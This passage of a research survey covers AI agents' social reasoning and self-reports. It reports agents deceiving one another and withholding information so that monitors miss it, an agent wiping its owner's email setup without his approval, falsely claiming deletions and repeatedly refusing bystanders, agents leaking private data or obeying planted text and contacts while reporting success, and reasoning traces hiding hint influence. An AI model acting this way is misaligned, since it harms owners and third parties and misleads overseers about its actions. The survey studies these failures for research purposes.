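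Yadav and colleagues then paid agents a small bonus, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece they shared. Output nearly tripled for o3 and rose by 75% for GPT-5 mini, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The bonus gave agents no information about what their partners knew, so the gain must have come from a change in what the agents were trying to do. But spelling out the best policy, without any payment, also raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5 mini's. Apparently, part of the problem was that these models had read an instruction to cooperate as an invitation to trade. They lacked a motive to help only in the sense that their policies did not favour helping unless the prompt rewarded it or made it explicit.

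The same method could help distinguish the causes of failures in the simulated house. An agent that sends a cabinet's location too late may not have realised that its partner needed it, or may have been pursuing a private goal, and the transcripts would look alike. Reminding the agent of what its partner doesn't know should help in the first case, while offering a bonus for sharing should help in the second.

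### Deception without instructions

Agents sometimes mislead one another without being asked to. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put agents running on GPT-5.4 into a simulated settlement where they gathered resources and could write to each other freely. The prompts mentioned neither deception nor strategy. The researchers classed 28.65% of messages as deceptive among agents whose goals were fully aligned, 21.65% among competitors, and 19.31% in groups with mixed goals.

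Agents with the same goals deceived one another most, which seems odd. One reason is that the competitors often stopped talking and hoarded what they had. Among the aligned agents, rounds of impulsive deception outnumbered premeditated ones by about four to one, and among competitors it was the other way round. Deception counted as premeditated if the agent's private plan already showed an intention to deceive. A false message without such a plan is hard to tell from a mistake, like the car-selling agent's false statement about the brakes after the garage had sent it the wrong invoice, so the figure for aligned agents may include many mistakes. But fabrication also became two to seven times as common towards the end, as the settlement ran out of resources, and random error alone would not explain that increase.

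The planned deceptions are the clearer sign of functional theory of mind. In 61% to 93% of the premeditated rounds, the agents sent no deceptive message and instead withheld information as planned. To do this on purpose, an agent has to represent what the others don't know and how they would act if they knew it. A monitor that checks each message for falsehoods will miss this kind of deception, because detecting it requires knowing what the agent knew, who needed to hear it, and why the agent didn't tell them.

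## What deployed agents get wrong about the people around them

A deployed agent has an owner, but it also deals with people the owner has never mentioned, some of whom want things the owner would not. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of live agents fail. The agents often misjudged whom they worked for, what other people were entitled to know, and what they themselves could do.

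### Six agents in a shared laboratory

The researchers built the agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, files, tools and a long-term memory. Four agents, including Ash and Jarvis, ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine, which ran day and night. The agent could run any command on this machine and edit the files that held its own instructions. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled it. Everyone else was a "non-owner" with no authority over it.

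The agents first emailed members of the laboratory to introduce themselves. The researchers could then test the agents however they liked, and they found at least ten serious security breaches. They also reported several attacks that the agents resisted. Three of the cases show most clearly how the agents handled other people.

In the first, a researcher called Natalie asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret, and Ash agreed. Ash then revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, so Natalie asked Ash to delete the email containing the password. Ash's email software had no delete function, but Natalie kept pressing, and Ash eventually suggested what it called a "nuclear" solution, resetting its email program altogether. It checked with Natalie again before going ahead, but never asked Chris, its owner. The reset wiped out an installation that had taken a long time to set up, and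 Chris had to rebuild it by hand. It also failed to protect the secret, because Chris could still see the email on the provider's website after Ash announced that it was gone. Ash could have suggested that Natalie change her password instead.

The agent Jarvis managed the mailbox of a fictional owner called Danny, whose emails contained his Social Security number, bank details and medical information. Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked for the Social Security number, but gave him the whole email unredacted when he asked for that instead.

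In the third case, Ash had wronged six researchers by naming them without their consent in a published account of its first week. One of them, Alex, complained. Ash apologised and offered to remove his name, which would have been a reasonable remedy, but Alex dismissed that offer and every one that followed. Ash went on to delete all the researchers' names from its memory files, show Alex what it had removed, and promise to leave the chat server for good. It then refused to help people who had no part in the dispute. More than a dozen times it announced that it was done responding, and each time it replied to the next person who wrote. This went on for over an hour, until Chris told Ash that the server was its own and it could stay, which it did.

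### What the agents lacked

Shapira and colleagues trace failures like these to three things the agents lacked. One is a stakeholder model, a representation of whom an agent serves, who else its actions affect, and what it owes each of them. Without it, agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or forcefully. To handle Natalie's request properly, Ash needed to represent that Chris relied on the email program and that Natalie could not consent to its loss on his behalf. Ash owed Natalie the secrecy it had promised her, but it failed in its duty not to destroy one person's property to please another. Jarvis failed to keep Danny's confidence because it did not represent that his emails were meant for particular readers and that the man asking for them was not one of them.

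The agents also lacked a self-model, a representation of their own abilities, limits, resources and visibility to others. Ash did not consider that resetting a program on its own machine would leave the message on the provider's server. It told Alex that the record of his name was gone, although the name was still in their conversation. It promised to leave a server that only an administrator could remove it from. In each case it failed in its duty to report its actions accurately or to promise only what it could do. The researchers rate the agents on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 2, an agent can carry out well-defined subtasks by itself. At level 3, it can also recognise when a situation is beyond it and hand over to a person. The agents took actions suited to level 4 but had a level 2 understanding.

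The third and last thing the agents lacked was a reliable place to deliberate in private. OpenClaw lets owners hide a model's reasoning from the chat, but an agent can still reveal secrets in the files it writes, in its summaries of tool output, or by posting in the wrong channel. Ash revealed that Natalie had a secret by posting in a public Discord channel that it would reply to her "silently via email only". This broke its promise of confidentiality before it had used the email program. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a private workspace might not have helped. An agent also has to know which of its channels other people can read, and that knowledge is part of a self-model, so the third lack is largely a special case of the second.

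### How well the diagnosis fits

The study did not test OpenClaw as its developers intend it to be used. The developers warn that the agents are not suitable for multiple users and that untrusted people should have no direct access to an agent's channels. The researchers ignored this advice and removed the usual restrictions on tools. They also did not try to estimate how often agents fail. Twenty experts were looking for weaknesses, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt. A single case shows that a weakness exists, but not how often an ordinary owner would encounter it. All three cases above involved Kimi K2.5, so they are not direct evidence about Claude, although the Claude agents also moved files and ran commands for people who had no authority over them.

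The agents resisted some determined attempts to manipulate them. Ash refused to forge the sender of an email, however the researcher reframed the request. An agent decoded a hidden message, recognised it as an attack and declined to pass it on. Jarvis had just handed over Danny's emails, but refused when the same man asked it to alter them. The requests that agents refused mostly looked like well-known kinds of wrongdoing, such as forgery, tampering or asking for a Social Security number, while those they agreed to looked like ordinary service. One would expect this pattern if the agents relied on the surface features of a request and did not work out who was asking and why. Doug and Mira correctly rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over his accounts, but their check was unreliable because they asked the account that the impostor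 had supposedly taken over.

The researchers inferred the three lacks from behaviour. They did not examine the models' activations or test an agent that had what the others were missing, and some of their own evidence suggests that "no stakeholder model" is too strong. Ash obeyed at once when Chris told it that it didn't have to leave. In another test, somebody in the same channel took Chris's name, and Ash detected this because the account number was different, though the same trick later worked in a new channel. So Ash had some representation of its owner and gave him priority when he spoke, but failed to consider him when he was absent. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified that Mary was unaware of the mould in the crisps, but often used this only after a reminder.

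The same is true of an agent's model of itself. When a researcher asked Ash to keep watch on a file, it started two background programs with nothing to make them stop, and reported that the setup was complete. The researcher then asked what would happen if it did this for ten files. Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources and programs that would be hard to shut down later, but it left its own two programs running.

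The escalating apology may have a different cause. Shapira and colleagues suspect that Ash gave way because its training had rewarded it for being helpful and responsive to people in distress. If so, a better understanding of what Alex wanted might not have changed its behaviour much. Ash did recognise at one point that a demand was disproportionate and refused to delete its whole memory file, but it then agreed to leave the server.

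### The same mistakes in newer models

Later studies have tested these weaknesses under controlled conditions, so we can say how common they are. The most useful, *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, September 2026), tested 16 models using 618 tasks in a simulated world of email, payment and shopping apps. Lia and Dipta added things to the tasks that might lead an agent astray. In one task, the user asks the agent to set a new password that she has chosen, but a friend has emailed her to say she should use a longer one. The friend is a real contact but has no authority over the task, so an agent that sets the friend's password has disobeyed the user. Other versions of the task contain planted text, such as a fake message from the payment company, or a contact's request that would require the agent to use an app the task doesn't involve.

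The table shows how often a model did the wrong thing in runs where all these hazards were present and it had read the relevant message.

| Model | Obeyed a contact over the user | Obeyed planted text | Made changes in an app outside the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 1% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37% | 0% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 3% | 33% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54% | 26% | 27% |
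| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55% | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 17% | 39% |
| Average of 16 models | 46% | 20% | 24% |

Shapira and colleagues called obedience to planted text a structural weakness, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of tokens. The best newer models have nearly stopped obeying such text, at least in this test, but the planted messages were fixed in advance, and a real attacker would keep trying new ones. The newer models have improved much less at resisting instructions from contacts. Claude Fable 5.1 almost never followed the planted text (the 0% in the table is rounded down) but obeyed a contact in more than a third of cases. A fake message from a payment company resembles the frauds that developers train models to spot, while an email from a friend looks ordinary. To see that the email should not change the task,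 an agent needs a stakeholder model that represents who is entitled to change it.

The figures for contacts probably overstate the problem. In most tasks, the researchers had added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's recent messages before starting, and in the password task they added that some might be about the job. A human assistant could easily take that as permission to act on the messages. The agents were also told never to ask for confirmation, which would have been the obvious solution. But they could still have done what the user asked and mentioned her friend's suggestion. Instead, in a version of the tasks where the contact's message was the only hazard, agents that read it both followed it and reported success about half the time. The user, like Chris, would believe the agent had done what it said.

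Agents also still often share information they shouldn't. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on somebody's behalf, and Claude Opus 4.7 disclosed something it shouldn't have in 13.7% of scenarios. GPT-5.4 did so in 18.8%, a rate kept down only by its refusing 41.9% of the scenarios outright. It leaked information in 32.4% of those it attempted. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, found the same trade-off between protecting information and being helpful when only some users were allowed to see the information. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for protecting it, but only 60.4 for serving the users who were allowed to see it. The trade-off is not inevitable, since the open model GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 for protection and 92.9 for serving those users.

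Models also struggle to keep track of who will read their answers. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) gave models private background about an employee and had them answer a colleague's question on that employee's behalf, either in a one-to-one conversation or in a workplace group chat. In both conditions, the model had a note saying who should not receive sensitive information. GPT-5.5 leaked sensitive information in 14% of the one-to-one conversations and 27% of the group ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% and 23%. Qwen3 14B, a small open model that reasons privately before it answers, went from 41% to 63%. Its failure to keep track of the audience despite that private reasoning supports Shapira and colleagues' doubt that a private place to deliberate would be enough on its own.

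### What better permissions would fix

Two of the three original disasters could have been prevented without improving the agents' understanding of people. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of security reports about OpenClaw, recommends granting an agent authority separately for each tool, action and task, and making its actions open to review. Ash's email program would have survived if Ash had needed Chris's approval for any destructive command, and a working delete button would also have helped. If Jarvis had been unable to open Danny's mailbox for anyone else, the Social Security number would have stayed private.

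*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes agents whose owner withdrew approval partway through a task. Every model usually went ahead with the action if it wasn't told of the change, and did so less often if it was. An agent cannot infer a change that has left no trace in anything it can see, however well it understands people. In such cases, the only thing that can work is for software to check the approval again when the action takes effect.

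Permissions work less well when the agent's job involves sharing information. Suppose Danny asks Jarvis to send his accountant an email thread about a refund. The accountant needs the bank details in it but not the medical history. A filter could catch a Social Security number by its format, but it couldn't catch a personal secret about Natalie in another thread that way, because secrets have no set format. Jarvis would have to work out from the content what Natalie would mind other people knowing and what the accountant needs.

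There is some evidence that agents share information more appropriately when prompted to think about what others believe. In *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026), groups of three to five agents shared information through public and private channels, and each agent had a policy on what it could reveal. Prompting GPT-4o to track what the other agents believed cut its rate of serious privacy violations from 9.9% to 2.7% and made it better at sharing what the others needed. GPT-4o is an old model, and even GPT-5, the best in the study, reached only 62% on a combined score for sharing, asking, speed and privacy.

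Somebody also has to decide who has authority, and no general-purpose model can have this information in advance. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) gives the example of a university course in which the lecturer's agent may announce a new deadline but a student's agent may not, even if the two messages are identical. An owner can supply this part of a stakeholder model by writing it down for the agent. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving four models a verified list of everyone's role and authority, with a procedure for settling conflicts. The models had to choose between conflicting instructions from several users and then carry out the right ones. Qwen3-30B improved from 60% to 67%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 74% to 68%, and the other two did not change reliably. These models are no longer current, and the score also depends on how carefully a model follows details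 such as word limits. But the result suggests that an agent can have a correct list of who has authority and still not use it well.

The apology to Alex is the hardest of the three cases to prevent with permissions. A rule could stop strangers from making Ash delete its memory or leave the server, but a rule that blocked every change a stranger asked for would also have stopped Ash from acting on Alex's fair first complaint, that Ash should not have published his name. Ash had to judge when it had done enough. That depended on how much harm it had caused, whether Alex's demands still had anything to do with that harm, and what the other people on the server would lose if Ash left. The second requires inference about Alex, but even a perfect understanding of his state of mind would not settle the rest, which requires weighing his interests against other people's.

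### Predicting people without attributing beliefs

Automated cars also have to deal with strangers, and they manage much of it without any explicit representation of what those strangers believe. A typical motion-forecasting system takes in the recent positions of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians, together with a map of the road, and estimates

P(future paths | past positions, map)

A self-driving car's prediction system assigns probabilities to the paths each nearby road user might take over the next few seconds. Engineers train it on recorded traffic and penalise it according to how far its predictions are from where people went. By Albrecht and Stone's broad definition, this is a model of other agents. Engineers often say that such a system predicts "intentions", but they usually mean a destination or a manoeuvre, such as a left turn, rather than a mental state that combines with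 a belief to produce an action.

Suppose one pedestrian steps into the road because she has seen the car slow down, and another because she hasn't seen the car. The network is trained only to predict where each of them will be. It might still learn to distinguish them, for instance from the way they walk or turn their heads, if that improved its predictions, but a good forecast doesn't prove that it has. The car can brake for both, so the difference often matters little for its immediate purposes. Traffic law also settles in advance most questions about who may go first.

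An email agent rarely has an option that is safe whatever the other person believes or wants. It also cannot work out what people are entitled to just by predicting what they will do. Jarvis could have predicted exactly what the man asking for Danny's emails would do next without knowing whether he had any right to read them.

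## Whether models can report their own internal states

Alex could check Ash's claim to have erased his name by scrolling up in the conversation. Much of what an agent says about itself is harder to check, including what it says about its internal states. It may write that it is unsure of an answer, that it didn't mean to delete a folder, or that it rejected an application because a document was missing. A language model has learned from many people's descriptions of their own minds, so it can write such sentences fluently whether or not its activations contain anything that matches them.

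### What counts as an introspective report

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspective. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true. | A model says that it knows a fact it doesn't know. |
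| Grounding | The description depends on the state, and would change if the state were different. | A model correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model", but only because its developers trained it to. |
| Internality | The state affects the description inside the network, and not by way of text the model has already written. | A model works out from its own odd earlier answers that somebody has manipulated it. |
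| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in the state, and the description comes from that representation. | Researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love". |

Suppose the agent selling the car writes, "I'm not certain the brakes were replaced." The sentence is grounded if the agent would not have written it had it encoded certainty instead. If the agent writes it because careful sellers usually do, it may still be true, but the buyer learns nothing from it about this agent's internal state on this occasion.

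A report that fails on internality can still be useful, but anyone who read the transcript could have made it. The last criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey tests it only indirectly. When researchers ask a model what it is thinking about, an urge to say "love" is enough to produce the right answer. That urge isn't enough when they ask whether the model notices any unexpected thought, because the answer has to begin with "yes" or "no".

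### Concept injection

Testing for grounding requires a state that the researcher knows about and can change. Concept injection provides one. To inject the concept of bread, a researcher goes through these steps:

1. Prompt the model with "Tell me about bread" and record the activations in one layer just before it starts to answer.
2. Do the same with many other words, and subtract their average from the recording for bread. What remains is a list of numbers, or vector, that stands for bread in particular.
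3. Start a new conversation. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, add the vector to its activations in the chosen layer.
5. Repeat the conversation without adding anything, to see how often the model reports a thought that isn't there.

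In symbols,

v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

h′ = h + αv

where a is the recorded activations, h the activations during the new conversation, h′ the altered ones and α the strength of the injection. If α is too small the model notices nothing, and if it is too large the model writes nonsense.

Lindsey ran this test on Claude models released up to August 2025, using 50 randomly chosen words. A response counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had the highest success rate, about 20%, with the best injection strength and a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic's publicly released models never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. So when one of these models did report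 a thought, one had nearly always been injected.

In one example, Lindsey injected the difference between Opus 4.1's activations on a prompt in capital letters and on an ordinary one. The model immediately reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It also called the thought "overly intense", but this may have been invented, since researchers can check only whether the model detected the injection and named the concept correctly.

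In a variation that comes closer to what an apology requires, Lindsey made it look as if Claude had answered a question with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called it an accident. But when he injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the answer, Claude often said it had meant to say the word and made up a reason for saying it. Injecting the concept after the answer didn't have this effect. Claude therefore seems to check its earlier activations for something like an intention, rather than only rereading the transcript. However, the reasons it gave were false, since the concept was there only because Lindsey had injected it.

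### Correct reports that bypass the state

An injected bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely in anything the model writes, including a sentence about its thoughts. The report "I am thinking about bread" can then be correct without any self-examination. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, gave this problem its name. Researchers want to find the causal chain

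intervention → internal state → report

but the same observations can come from

internal state ← intervention → report

in which the intervention produces both the state and a correct description of it, and the description would be the same without the state.

Causal bypassing affects more than concept injection. Researchers fine-tuned a model to prefer risky gambles, and it then described itself as risk-seeking, although nobody had shown it that description. The preference itself may have caused this report. Or the training may have stored the fact "I am risk-seeking" separately, in which case the model would keep saying so even if the preference disappeared. Stored self-knowledge of this kind is often good enough, but it is likely to fail in situations unlike anything in training, where people would most like to ask an agent what it is doing.

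Morris and Plunkett think the yes-or-no part of Lindsey's test mostly avoids the problem, because the concept of bread has nothing to do with the concept of being injected. A commenter on their post disagrees, comparing the model to a playwright who has bet that she can work the word "aardvark" into a play about brain stimulation. She will have the patient say, "Yes, I see an aardvark." Similarly, a vector that makes a model likely to bring up bread may make it say "yes" because that is the easiest way to get to the subject. Lindsey tried a prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could bring up the injected concept without saying "yes". Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, so this probably isn't the main explanation for Claude.

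A cruder bypass is that injection may push a model towards "yes" whatever the question. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found this in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Their strongest injection raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 logits when they asked about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Over all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical.

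Lindsey had checked whether injection simply made Claude say "yes" more often, and it did not do so on unrelated questions. *Introspection or entropy?*, a study of 14 open models, argues that counting answers can miss a shift towards "yes". If "yes" starts out extremely unlikely, as when the question is whether the Earth is flat, its score can rise a long way before the answer changes. The study found that injection tends to weaken any confident answer, moving a firm "no" towards "yes" and vice versa. In principle, this could explain some of Claude's detections too, but testing that would require access to Claude's activations.

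Hahami and colleagues then designed a test that a model cannot pass just by becoming more likely to say "yes". They showed Llama ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which one. Llama chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. It could do both only when the injection was in the first few layers. So although its answers to the simpler yes-or-no question were uninformative, even this small model can report something about its activations that isn't in the text.

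### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

Naming the injected concept is harder than noticing the injection. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections but named the right concept in only 13.9% of trials. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in any of the 80 trials without one.

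Qwen guessed "apple" in 74.8% of its 4,733 wrong answers, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should sometimes have been related to it, such as "church" for "cathedral". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. They compare this with a 1977 psychological account in which people who are asked why they did something often invent a plausible reason.

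*Introspection or entropy?* supports the same conclusion. The study injected one concept, such as masquerades, and asked about another, such as oceans. None of its 14 models was reliably more likely to say "yes" when asked about the injected concept instead.

A model that says "yes" when asked about an injection hasn't necessarily detected one. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about as often when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when they asked about Qwen itself. With an injection at one of the better layers, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and it agreed in 16.3% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the same layer, it detected its own injections more often than it gave these false answers, so some real sensitivity remains after accounting for them.

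In an independent attempt to repeat Lindsey's result, Llama 3.1 405B did not meet all of Lindsey's conditions in any of 400 trials with an injection. This can be reconciled with Lederman and Mahowald's findings. The replication used only two concepts and a compressed version of the model, and it injected the concepts much deeper in the network than the layer where Lederman and Mahowald had the most success with Llama. It also required detection, correct naming and coherent text in the same answer, which Llama rarely manages at any layer. The failure still counts against the idea that any large model with the usual training will do what Claude did.

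*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) suggests a simpler reading of the whole literature, that models may detect only that something is unusual, not that their activations have been altered. In Lindsey's design, both are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that detects only unusualness will still get full marks. The researchers separated the two by adding trials with no injection but a strange prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often reported injections on these trials too. When the researchers offered three answers (altered text, altered activations or neither), Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered "neither".

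The same paper shows that a test can easily appear to require introspection when it doesn't. In an earlier study, researchers labelled sentences about right and wrong conduct according to a model's activations, and the model learned to predict the labels from examples. But a simple classifier given only the words predicted comparable labels just as well. When Singh and colleagues redefined the labels so that they no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common answer.

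Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own representations, much as a computer program can inspect its variables as well as use them. If a rule printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold, the report would be accurate and grounded, but few people would call it self-knowledge. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspective, provided that the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. But for someone who wants to know why an agent deleted her photographs, it matters a great deal whether the agent can report the content of a state or only that something was odd. The open models do poorly at reporting content under either definition.

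### How detection works and what suppresses it

Two groups have traced how an injection leads to a report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the open model Gemma 3 27B. Some components in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance. Others in later layers produce the default answer "no". When the earlier components are active enough, they switch off the later ones and the model answers "yes". Naming the concept depends on largely different components in later layers, which fits the wrong guesses about apples.

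Zou and colleagues found a similar split in function among attention heads in three smaller models. The models had to say which of ten words the researchers had altered, or answer "none". One small set of heads influenced whether a model reported any change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which word it picked. Redirecting those later heads to a different word usually made the model report that word instead. This is good evidence of grounding, because the report changed when the researchers changed the internal signal.

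Models seem able to detect some internal states that they deny by default. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and correct naming from 4.6% to 24.1%, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. Training a single small vector into the model raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without meaningfully increasing false positives. Training a model to deny having thoughts may therefore teach it to deny some that it could detect.

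Macar and colleagues also asked which stage of training produces the ability, using versions of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B saved after each stage. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the model often claimed to detect thoughts, but no more often when one was present than when none was. It began to distinguish the two cases after direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The researchers then trained the fine-tuned version in several ways on 5,000 such pairs.

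| Further training | Detection rate minus false-positive rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Preferred answers contrasted with rejected ones | +14.4 |
| The same with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Imitation of the preferred answers only | −13.5 |
| Imitation of the rejected answers only | −16.2 |
| The same contrast with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

Training the model to imitate good answers did not help it report its internal states, but training it to contrast them with worse answers did. The topic of the answer pairs hardly mattered, so the model wasn't learning facts about introspection from them. Much of the improvement comes from the model no longer raising false alarms, which makes real detections stand out. Nobody has explained why the contrast has this effect.

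The wording of the prompt can matter as much as training. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking the question. The model could not be responding to a continuing disturbance, because the injection had ended, or to anything strange in its own words, because the researchers had fixed the text in advance. With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of a "yes" answer from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier activations, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

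The researchers also looked at what the model would have answered if it had stopped at each layer. With the informative document, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% a few layers before the end, then fell sharply in the last two or three. So the network carried a much stronger signal of the injection than its final answer showed.

Other results in the study count against the idea that the document helped by telling the model how to introspect. When the question asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", meaningless filler text of the same length gave the highest accuracy, 84%. Falsely telling the model that researchers had retrained it worked about as well as telling it the truth. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Prompts clearly affect whether a detection signal reaches the answer, but nobody can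 yet predict which prompt will help which model.

### A state that changes behaviour but not the report

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, November 2026) tested whether models can tell when a pain-related direction in their activations is active. Other researchers had found this direction in open models, where it separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant things. Unlike bread, which makes no difference to what a model does, this direction affects behaviour. Adding it made fine-tuned models more willing to choose harmful actions.

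Ferrara added the direction while a model did a neutral task, then asked in a new message whether anything had changed and, if so, what. The model could answer pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. In one comparison, the model saw its own altered answer without the direction being added, which shows how much the model can infer from the text alone. The main runs used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B.

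The models did not report the state. Qwen2.5-32B never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials. The smaller models almost never answered correctly with both the state and the text when they answered incorrectly with the text alone. Ferrara also kept the direction active during the question and answer, in case the state had faded by then. At about the strength used in the original research, models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

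A probe on the activations just before the report still distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The state also affected the model's choices. When Ferrara offered Qwen2.5-32B a choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it chose deletion at least 80% of the time with the pain direction active, but never more than 29% of the time with the sadness direction active. This is an experimental version of the earlier example of the deleted folder. The agent would probably report afterwards that nothing had influenced its choice.

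"Pain" may be the wrong name for the state. When Ferrara had models complete "I feel", the direction made them write "guilty", "ashamed" or "worthless" and never anything about physical pain, so a model might be right not to choose the word. But that wouldn't explain why the models also didn't report any change. Without its fine-tuned additions, Qwen2.5-32B answered "nothing" in all 17,640 reports. The result is little evidence about whether a model can suffer, because it concerns only whether the model reports a state that researchers can find by other means.

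The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models had the capacity to report the state despite this failure. After brief training on 80 tasks, they reported it correctly on every held-out task, even though the text was identical in all conditions. The skill carried over poorly to other states. Models trained to report some states reported no state for many new ones, or gave them the name of a similar state from training. Ferrara's earlier study, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), found the same gap between activations and reports for other interventions in eight open models.

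Claude might do better here, since all of these models are far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026 and it did better than most models on Lindsey's test. But an agent's report that nothing is influencing it is very weak evidence, at least until someone has shown that the same agent would report an influence if there were one.

### Written reasoning as a self-report

Most people who want to know why a model did something read its reasoning trace. The trace is an unusual self-report because the answer can depend on it. When a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing out steps, the trace has to contain much of the work. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful (to reflect what determined the answer) when a model needs it to perform well. It also cites evidence that models sometimes keep reasoning long after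 they have settled on an answer.

The standard test of faithfulness plants a hint. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version:

1. Give the model open-ended questions and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for instance a remark that a professor thinks the answer is 12.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. Since it had been right before, and is unlikely to hit on the same wrong answer by luck, the hint almost certainly caused the change.
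4. Have another model read the reasoning and judge whether it admits that the hint influenced the answer.

The score is the share of the switched answers whose reasoning admits the influence:

faithfulness = (answers that switched and admit the hint) / (answers that switched)

Tests of this kind in 2023 and 2025 showed that models often follow a hint without mentioning it. *Lie to Me* (March 2026) covers 12 reasoning models. In 10,276 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged hints most often (89.9%) and Seed-1.6-Flash least often (39.7%). Rates differed widely between models from the same company and between marking methods. A second method lowered OLMo-3.1-32B-Think's rate from 81.0% to 71.9% but raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's to 97.6%.

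Agents take in most of their information through tools, so tests that put a hint in the question are a poor match for what agents encounter. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) tested 15 open models with cues about the user's preferences, placed either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model can learn the user's political leaning from a profile, emails or browsing history. This material either stated the preference in a summary or left the model to infer it. The researchers then checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is stricter than checking whether it mentioned the preference.

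All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the material came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. For GLM 5.2 the difference between user message and tool was 8 percentage points, and for OLMo 3.1 32B it was 77. Gema and colleagues also calculate how often an answer follows the user's preference without any record of the decision:

unrecorded = following × (1 − recorded)

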